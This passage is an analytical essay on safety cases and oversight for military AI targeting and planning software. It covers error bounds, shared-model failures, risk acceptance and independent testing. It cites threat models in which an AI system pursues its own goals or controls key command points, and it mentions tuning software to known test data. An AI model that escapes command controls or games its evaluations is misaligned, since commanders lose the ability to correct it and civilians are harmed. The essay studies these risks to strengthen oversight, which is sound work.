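Below is one invented part of a safety case. It concerns the ranking program and vehicles that carry a medical emblem.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the division's present sector, when a marked medical vehicle is in view, version 7 of the ranking program places it among the top ten targets no more than once in 100 times |
| Evidence | The program ranked 300 independent sightings recorded in the past month and never placed a medical vehicle in the top ten; ground teams confirmed what each vehicle was |
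| Argument | The version, sensors and sector are the same as in service; the recordings include night, rain and jamming about as often as the division meets them; 300 clean trials support a limit of about 1% |
| Strongest rebuttal | Ground teams could reach few vehicles near the front, where the program may rank objects as more urgent |
| Voiding event | The contractor installs any new version |
| Expiry and owner | 30 days; a named officer on the division's staff |

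The wording "when a marked medical vehicle is in view" makes the claim depend less on how often such vehicles appear. Suppose they appear on one screen in ten and the program wrongly selects 1% of them. The error then occurs on only one in 1,000 of all screens. During a mass evacuation, every screen might show a medical vehicle, and the same program would make the error on one screen in 100. A claim of one error per 1,000 screens would then be false, even though the software hadn't changed.

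The rebuttal is serious because if only 60 of the 300 sightings were near the front, the clean record there supports a limit of about 5%, not 1%. The staff could weaken the claim for the front, restrict it to the rear, or collect 240 more confirmed sightings near the front, perhaps by using drone video to follow vehicles to a field hospital. Until they do one of these, the case doesn't support the claim at the front, where it matters most.

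The claim also excludes unmarked vans carrying wounded people, so any safeguard for them needs its own claim and evidence. Even for marked vehicles, the limit isn't very reassuring, because with 40 sightings a day, a 1% error rate would put a medical vehicle on the officer's screen about twice every five days. The case includes that figure for the official who must accept or refuse the risk.

When version 8 arrives, the contractor can run it on the same 300 recordings overnight. But if the training team has studied the earlier results, it may have tuned the new version to those recordings. The division therefore needs a supply of sightings that the contractor hasn't seen. Collecting these may cost more than the software tests.

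### When every headquarters uses the same model

A safety argument that covers only one headquarters can miss the danger of using the same model everywhere. Suppose ten headquarters each have a 1% chance of being deceived by a certain enemy decoy. If their errors are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is deceived, and practically no chance that all ten are. If all ten use the same model and react identically, there is a 1% chance that all are deceived at once. The average number of errors is the same in both situations, so tests at a single headquarters couldn't distinguish them, but an army can recover much more easily from one misdirected division than from ten.

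Dependence on one model is already a practical issue. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that relying on a single model reduces the diversity of thought that lets commanders recognise what the model can't. If so, a second officer trained on the same system as the first might be a weaker check than one trained on a different system.

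Richard and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers. This helps only to the extent that the models fail differently, which testers would have to measure by trying them on the same difficult cases. Models trained on much the same text and images may fail on the same cases. Using several models also has drawbacks, since each model needs its own safety evidence and two neighbouring divisions might see different maps of the same enemy.

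In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that officers and soldiers can question, delay or refuse an order, so a corrupted order doesn't automatically spread through an army. If obedient software replaces them, whoever controls a few points near the top could control much of the force. Torges considers three threats: an outside hacker, an insider attempting a coup, and an AI system that makes catastrophic mistakes or pursues goals of its own.

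He proposes three kinds of safeguard, based on how states control nuclear weapons:

- **Integrity of command** means that forces act only on genuine orders. Units would check a cryptographic signature, and engineers would harden the systems that carry orders.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one point can reach and avoids a vulnerability that all parts share.
- **Soundness of command** is a check on genuine orders. It could require more than one party to commit the force, or allow those lower down to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

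At the hypothetical headquarters, signatures would stop an impostor's orders but not a real order based on a false map. Containment looks more useful against that kind of error. Technical controls could let each planning program task only its own division, and new versions could go to one headquarters before the others. A faulty update would then affect only one division, though several versions would have to run at once for a while.

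The nuclear comparison is weaker for soundness of command, because a nuclear launch is one rare decision that two people can give their full attention. A headquarters may approve hundreds of strikes a day, and a second signature on each could become as routine as the first. Requiring a second signature makes more sense for a few exceptional orders, such as an attack across a border. Software that refuses unlawful orders would also have to be independent of the software that proposes orders, because two copies of one model could make the same mistake.

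Torges expects commanders to favour the first two safeguards, which protect their control, and to resist the third, which limits it. His warning is mainly about future forces with few people left in them. At the hypothetical headquarters, an officer still approves every plan and soldiers still fire the guns. But shared errors can occur without full autonomy if many people trust the same output.

### Safety cases as paperwork

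The main objection is that safety cases have been done badly before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, described a safety case that took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few of them knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Fuel could reach hot pipes in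 a bay that had no fire suppression system, and the case didn't address the missing system.

He also criticised military safety cases in general for being too long, giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and aiming to show that equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Auditors checked that people had followed the process without checking whether the argument was right. He distrusted the elaborate diagrams that engineers use to present such arguments, because complexity can give false comfort. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints years earlier, so the problems were not unique to the Nimrod case.

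All of these faults could recur at the headquarters. The contractor is the obvious choice to write the safety case because it has the data and the expertise, but it also has an interest in concluding that the system is safe. Arguing ten claims for each of several programs could easily fill a thousand pages that no officer reads.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, which he calls "invaluable tools" when used properly. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write them, with a major role for operators and maintainers, and to keep them short and easy to understand. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because they should show that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. According to Haddon-Cave's 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The MAA External Audit Panel records that an independent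 Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010.

Defeaters partly counter the tendency to prove what the customer wants to hear, because they give doubts a formal place in the case. They work only if someone other than the contractor can add them. The officers who use the ranking program would be good candidates, since they would know that ground teams rarely reach vehicles near the front. It is harder for the service to write the whole case itself for learned software than for an aircraft, because it may not have the training data. If the planning program is built on a commercial language model, the contractor may not have it either. A workable arrangement would have the service own the claims and the argument, and the contractor supply evidence that the service can check.

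The headquarters' ranking program also changes every few weeks, a difficulty the Nimrod team didn't face. The Nimrod safety case took years, but the aircraft changed slowly. Engineers can automate much of the program's retesting, but people still have to reconsider the rebuttals for each new version. If they don't have time to do that properly, the contractor should release new versions less often.

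## How safe is safe enough, and who may decide?

Even when a safety case is sound, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that can't be determined from the evidence. In the example of the hypothetical headquarters, a ranking program with a 1% error rate would put a medical vehicle on the officer's target screen about twice every five days.

### Who accepts the risk

In the United States, the higher the assessed risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) also requires a user representative to agree before an official accepts a High or Serious risk. MIL-STD-882E defines this representative as a command or agency, not an individual user. Soldiers near the division's own artillery therefore have a say only through their commanders, while allied troops and civilians have no say at all.

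Acceptance is also limited to one configuration of the system and one set of operating conditions, as a briefing published by NDIA explains. If the contractor retrains the ranking program every four weeks, a strict reading would require 13 acceptances a year, and another when the division moves from farmland into a city. After fielding, new evidence can reopen a decision. The standard's examples, quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, include mishap reports and user feedback, but a family whose van the artillery hit is unlikely to file either.

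Britain treats risk to life and AI risk separately. For risk to life, named commanders called duty holders must show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, or refer it upwards. For AI, the Ministry of Defence also rates ethical risk by impact and likelihood. Minor and Moderate risks stay with the organisation that owns the system, and Major ones go to a department-wide body such as the investment committee. Severe and Critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior official or, in exceptional cases, to ministers, who answer to Parliament.

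The rating counts only the risk that would remain if every control worked as intended. This assumption is optimistic for a human check. In the earlier workload example, 35 errors got through on the busy day, and a rating that assumed the officer always performed as well as on a quiet day would leave out 25 of them.

On paper, the British policy gives affected people a larger role than the US procedure does. Project teams must identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess its impact on each group. Teams must also involve users in development and testing, and a footnote defines users to include people "affected by the system". Read literally, this would require teams to involve civilians. However, another footnote limits "end users" to the ministry's own people. It is also hard to see how a project team could consult the residents of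 a town the army may have to attack. An official would have to represent them, and the policy doesn't specify who.

### A fixed limit

One way to decide is to set a limit on harm in advance and reject any system that exceeds it. Civilian engineers do something similar with safety integrity levels, which specify how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. The last column below uses the earlier rule that n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

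| Level | Failures when needed | Reduction in risk | Clean independent trials to show the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | About 30,000 |

An officer who catches 80% of errors fails 20% of the time, which falls short of even level 1.

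To choose a level, engineers divide the rate of harm expected without the safeguard by the tolerable rate. Without it, two medical vehicles would be struck every five days, or about 146 a year. If the authorities would tolerate one strike in ten years, the safeguards must reduce the rate by a factor of 1,460, which requires level 3. If they would tolerate one a month, a reduction by a factor of about 12 is enough, which requires only level 1. The officer alone reduces the rate by a factor of five, which leaves about 29 strikes a year. Someone must decide what rate is tolerable, because it cannot be determined by testing the software.

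Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies are taking over the decision about how much risk to tolerate. They start from the views of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, experts should only measure a risk, and institutions that answer to the public should decide how much of it to tolerate. He regarded experts making that decision themselves as a sign of autocracy.

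Khlaaf and Myers West argue that an arms race with China is no excuse for abandoning publicly debated limits, because nuclear engineers could work under such limits during the Cold War. They find that AI developers have kept the terms of safety engineering but changed their meaning. A safety case should show that a system meets a limit set beforehand, but Google DeepMind's safety framework treats safety cases as a source of targets. Other companies promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but don't give a number or define the term. An official who sees the words "safety case" may therefore assume that a system has met a military standard when nobody has tested it against one.

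The argument is stronger on who should decide than on what has been lost. Khlaaf and Myers West say MIL-STD-882E defines thresholds for acceptable risk, but the standard lets an official accept even a High risk, so the US military had no firm limit on harm for AI companies to weaken. Starr's principle also applies to companies that want stricter limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Whatever their merits, those limits were set by a private company, and neither covered decision support.

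Safety limits for nuclear power also transfer poorly to war. Starr proposed an upper bound of about one death per 10,000 people a year, close to the ordinary risks of living. If 200,000 civilians lived in the division's sector, that would allow 20 deaths a year. But Starr was thinking of people who would use the electricity and could vote on the power station. The civilians in the sector may get nothing from the headquarters system, and they have no vote in the country that runs it. A public debate in Washington would make the limit more legitimate for Americans without giving those civilians a say. Khlaaf and Myers West touch on this when they write that governments must decide whom to keep safe.

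One large advantage of a fixed limit is still that a learned system can fail to meet it. If officials write down "one strike on a medical vehicle in ten years" before the tests, they will find it harder to decide afterwards that 29 a year is acceptable.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The British principle may not set a single number at which a system is safe enough, because it requires those responsible to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This works well for cheap improvements, such as showing the age of each report beside a target.

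The principle works less well when a safeguard also leads to deaths. Suppose the two-minute confirmation rule for mobile targets saves ten civilians a month, but the rocket launchers that escape because of it kill four soldiers. If every life counts equally, the army should adopt the rule. If a commander values one soldier as much as five civilians, the soldiers' deaths count as 20 against a benefit of 10, and it becomes arguable whether the loss is grossly disproportionate. The principle doesn't supply these weights, so a project team that applies it is choosing them, even if it never states them.

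Retraining a system that learns its behaviour from data costs little compared with redesigning an aircraft, so there will nearly always be another practicable improvement, such as adding 500 more pictures of ambulances to the training data. But evidence gathered on one version applies less well to the next, so a team that makes every inexpensive improvement may never have a version whose risk it knows. It seems more sensible to count the cost of retesting as part of the cost of each improvement, which would favour fewer and larger updates.

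The principle can also justify a dangerous system if nobody knows how to make it safer. British civilian regulators therefore combine it with an upper limit, normally one death per 10,000 people a year for risks imposed on the public. The ministry's AI policy sets no numerical limit. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, however, it requires staff to halt deployment or development safely until they can manage the risk.

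### No worse than the staff it replaces

The third standard compares the software with people. According to the UK MoD, teams must check whether existing performance targets remain acceptable when AI replaces or assists human decisions. If the targets are still acceptable, the team may aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent". This standard is appealing because human staffs also kill the wrong people, and it would be perverse to reject a program that made half as many mistakes.

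Supporters of military AI can cite Larry Lewis, an analyst who worked on the US military's studies of civilian casualties and later at the research organisation CNA. He found that about half of the US-caused civilian casualties he examined in Afghanistan occurred because troops mistook civilians for fighters and attacked them. Most of the others occurred when troops hit civilians while attacking something else. Lewis has argued that AI could help reduce both kinds of harm.

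The finding shows that misidentification was a major problem and that there is a lot of room to improve on human performance. It doesn't show that AI would do better, because Lewis studied what people had done and didn't test software. It also gives only a share of the casualties, and comparing people with AI requires an error rate. If half of all casualties came from misidentification, troops could have been wrong about one target in ten or one in a thousand. The military's records are also least reliable for this kind of mistake. If a report listed a dead farmer as a fighter and nobody corrected it, his death wouldn't appear among the civilian casualties.

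Better recognition of objects would have prevented only some of these deaths. In February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province and killed up to 23 civilians. A drone crew had watched the convoy for more than three hours, and the military inquiry blamed the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting. The crew recognised the vehicles but misjudged who was inside and what they intended. A program that noticed children in the video might have helped, but one trained on the judgements of similar crews could have learned to make the same mistake.

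Software can increase total harm even if it identifies targets better than people do. Suppose a human staff causes 100 civilian casualties in a campaign, 50 through misidentification and 50 in other ways. If the software halves the casualties from misidentification per strike, the same number of strikes would cause 25 + 50 = 75 casualties. But if it also lets the headquarters carry out twice as many strikes, the total rises to 150, which is 50% more than the human staff caused. To compare the two fairly, evaluators have to state whether they are counting harm per decision, per month or per military objective. If the extra strikes end the war sooner, counting harm per objective could favour the software.

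A human baseline also depends on which people are tested. A contractor could easily match the human score of 48% in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, where staff faced problems outside their usual training.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard altogether. They argue that AI fails in ways that are unpredictably different from human failures, so engineers should judge it as they judge other safety-critical technology. Their objection is convincing when the comparison uses averages. A staff and a program could both misidentify 2% of vehicles, but the staff's errors might be scattered while the program's all involve one model of ambulance. The objection is less convincing as a reason to ignore the comparison, because the army will choose targets with or without the program. Doing worse than a competent staff is a good reason to reject a program, but doing equally well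 is a weak reason to accept it, particularly if it works faster.

### Moratorium, accreditation or speed

The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, draws a more radical conclusion. It argues that no evidence currently supports a positive answer to many basic questions about military AI, including whether anyone can validate it to the level that safety-critical work needs. It sees this as a strong case for a moratorium on military uses until rigorous evidence exists. The proposal applies an ordinary principle of safety engineering, that whoever wants to impose a risk bears the burden of proof. An airline, for example, can't carry passengers while it is still looking for evidence that the aircraft can fly.

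The moratorium's wording is too broad, since it would also stop the army from using AI to schedule truck repairs. A lack of public evidence also doesn't prove that no evidence exists, although it leaves outsiders with no reason to be confident. And one country's moratorium wouldn't bind its enemies. A narrower version avoids the first problem and is easier to defend. It would forbid using learned software to choose targets until someone has stated the use, set a limit on harm and shown that the system meets it. The British ministry starts from the opposite presumption. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver safely, but thinks it "much more likely" that a given concept could be delivered safely if the team follows the policy.

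Others think the necessary rules already exist. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency proposes that the government accredit each model for a specific use rather than approve it generally as "safe for government". A general-purpose model could coordinate the work, while narrower programs, each tested for one function, would carry it out. Testers would score accuracy against the conditions of the mission. The proposal is based on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires rigorous verification and realistic testing.

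This is probably the most practical of the proposals. It would suit the headquarters' fusion program, whose job is narrow enough to score. It would suit the planning program less well, because testers can't agree on a list of correct plans, and the coordinating model would also need a test. The article also claims that high-quality AI is the safest AI. Accuracy helps, but acting on an accurate recommendation after it has waited 14 minutes in an officer's queue can still kill a family.

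The military case against waiting is that delay also leads to deaths. In February 2005, US Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon didn't make such vehicles a top priority until 2007, and troops continued to die in less protected ones in the meantime. The Pentagon's inspector general later criticised the Marine Corps for failing to act on the request. Similarly, if the headquarters system would prevent five deaths a month by spotting rocket launchers sooner, delaying it for a six-month test would result in 30 deaths that no report on the software would record.

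This argument deserves more weight than critics usually give it, but it depends on knowing the system's benefit. Engineers understood why a raised, V-shaped hull protects a crew from a blast, but without tests, nobody knows whether the headquarters system prevents five deaths a month or causes five. The harm that delay may cause is therefore a good reason to pay for more testers, test sooner and begin with limited roles, but not to skip the tests that would show whether delay causes harm at all.

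### What the rules require now

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Changes that result from machine learning require new testing.

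The directive explicitly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It would cover a target-ranking function built into a missile launcher, because its description of semi-autonomous weapons includes finding and prioritising possible targets. It can exclude the same function in headquarters software if that software counts as a separate information system. The Cipher Brief's proposal would therefore extend the directive's standard to software that the text doesn't clearly cover.

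The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 covers decision support and is mainly about speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want. He ordered that new commercial models reach users within 30 days of public release and that contracts allow any lawful use. He also created a board that can waive internal requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The 30-day deadline leaves enough time for automated tests that run overnight, but it would leave little for an exercise with officers and planted errors.

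The UK MoD's policy explicitly covers decision support. It requires a hazard analysis for AI, tests across and beyond the declared operating conditions, and monitoring in service. If AI supports an important or risky decision, a subject expert should check its output. Documents produced with AI must be labelled as such, which would have helped the commanders who received the false report about a Chinese ship. But the ministry calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that can't comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk.

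The policy answers some earlier criticism. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, written when Britain published its strategy in 2022, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues warned that existing safety regimes would often be insufficient for AI. They named command and control as an area where premature use was a danger, and wanted the ministry to set some red lines in advance. The ministry has since written AI-specific requirements, but it declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does its job.

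NATO's revised AI strategy, adopted in July 2024, is broad enough to cover decision support. It reaffirms six principles of responsible use, including lawfulness, reliability and traceability, and calls for a network for testing AI across the alliance. It sets no limit on harm and leaves most implementation to members. NATO's review board for data and AI has also been developing a certification standard. The question is a practical one for NATO because it bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

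| Rule | Does it reach the headquarters system? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only the parts that belong to a weapon system | Human judgement, realistic testing, senior review of some weapons |
| US AI strategy (2026) | Yes | Deadlines for fielding and power to waive internal rules |
| UK MoD policy (2024) | Yes, by name | Hazard analysis, testing, monitoring and a halt rule, with room to adapt |
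| NATO strategy (2024) | Yes, in general terms | Shared principles and plans for testing |

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing the American gap by changing the definition of the regulated systems. Stricter oversight would apply to any system that needs machine learning to function, carries risks specific to machine learning, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without a human supervisor. The ranking and planning programs would clearly qualify. The fusion program probably would too, because it determines which objects reach the other programs. The definition doesn't supply the tests, but a contractor could no longer avoid them by leaving the final decision to fire to an officer.

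### Who can check from outside?

In 1983 Congress created an independent test office in the Pentagon, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, because it doubted that the military services would report frankly on their own weapons. The director oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that an internal review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

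The cut reduced the number of people outside the services who can question a test plan or dispute a result, though the services still run their own operational tests. The timing is awkward for learned systems, which need repeated tests and specialists who are hard to hire. No published figures show how many AI tests now go without independent review.

Other reviewers are less independent. The Department of Defense requires periodic reviews by technical experts free of influence from the program office, but the service's acquisition executive, who accepts High risks, also approves the reviewers. In Britain, every major part of the Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal. These officers belong to the organisations whose projects they oversee. The ministry also consults an ethics panel with outside members. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory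 Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that officials asked the panel about putting the AI policy into practice and did not seek comments on the text at that stage.

Outsiders face two layers of secrecy, which Khlaaf and Myers West say make each other worse. The developer of a commercial model treats its training data and internal tests as trade secrets, and the military classifies how it uses the model. A university researcher can test the public version of a language model but not the headquarters' version, which has added data and instructions. Officials may know how the army uses the planning program but not what its supplier trained it on. The British policy requires suppliers who build on third-party software to argue convincingly that the software doesn't undermine confidence in the result, but it doesn't guarantee that the ministry can inspect that software.

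Secrecy also covers decisions about risk. The US Air Force (2023) says it keeps its main acquisition centre's database of accepted High and Serious risks on an internal site. In Britain, the toolkit for rating ethical risk was not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams. Outsiders can therefore read that a Critical risk goes to a senior official but cannot check how a team decides that a risk is Critical.

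Some of this secrecy is justified. If a test shows that the ranking program fails in one kind of fog, an enemy who read the result would know when to attack. But a ministry could still publish the limit on harm it had set, the number of independent trials behind its decision and the rank of the official who accepted the remaining risk. Publishing that a minister had accepted one wrongful strike a month on the strength of 30 trials would tell voters a good deal without helping an enemy much. Inspectors from outside the department, with security clearance, could check the rest of the file and report to a legislature.
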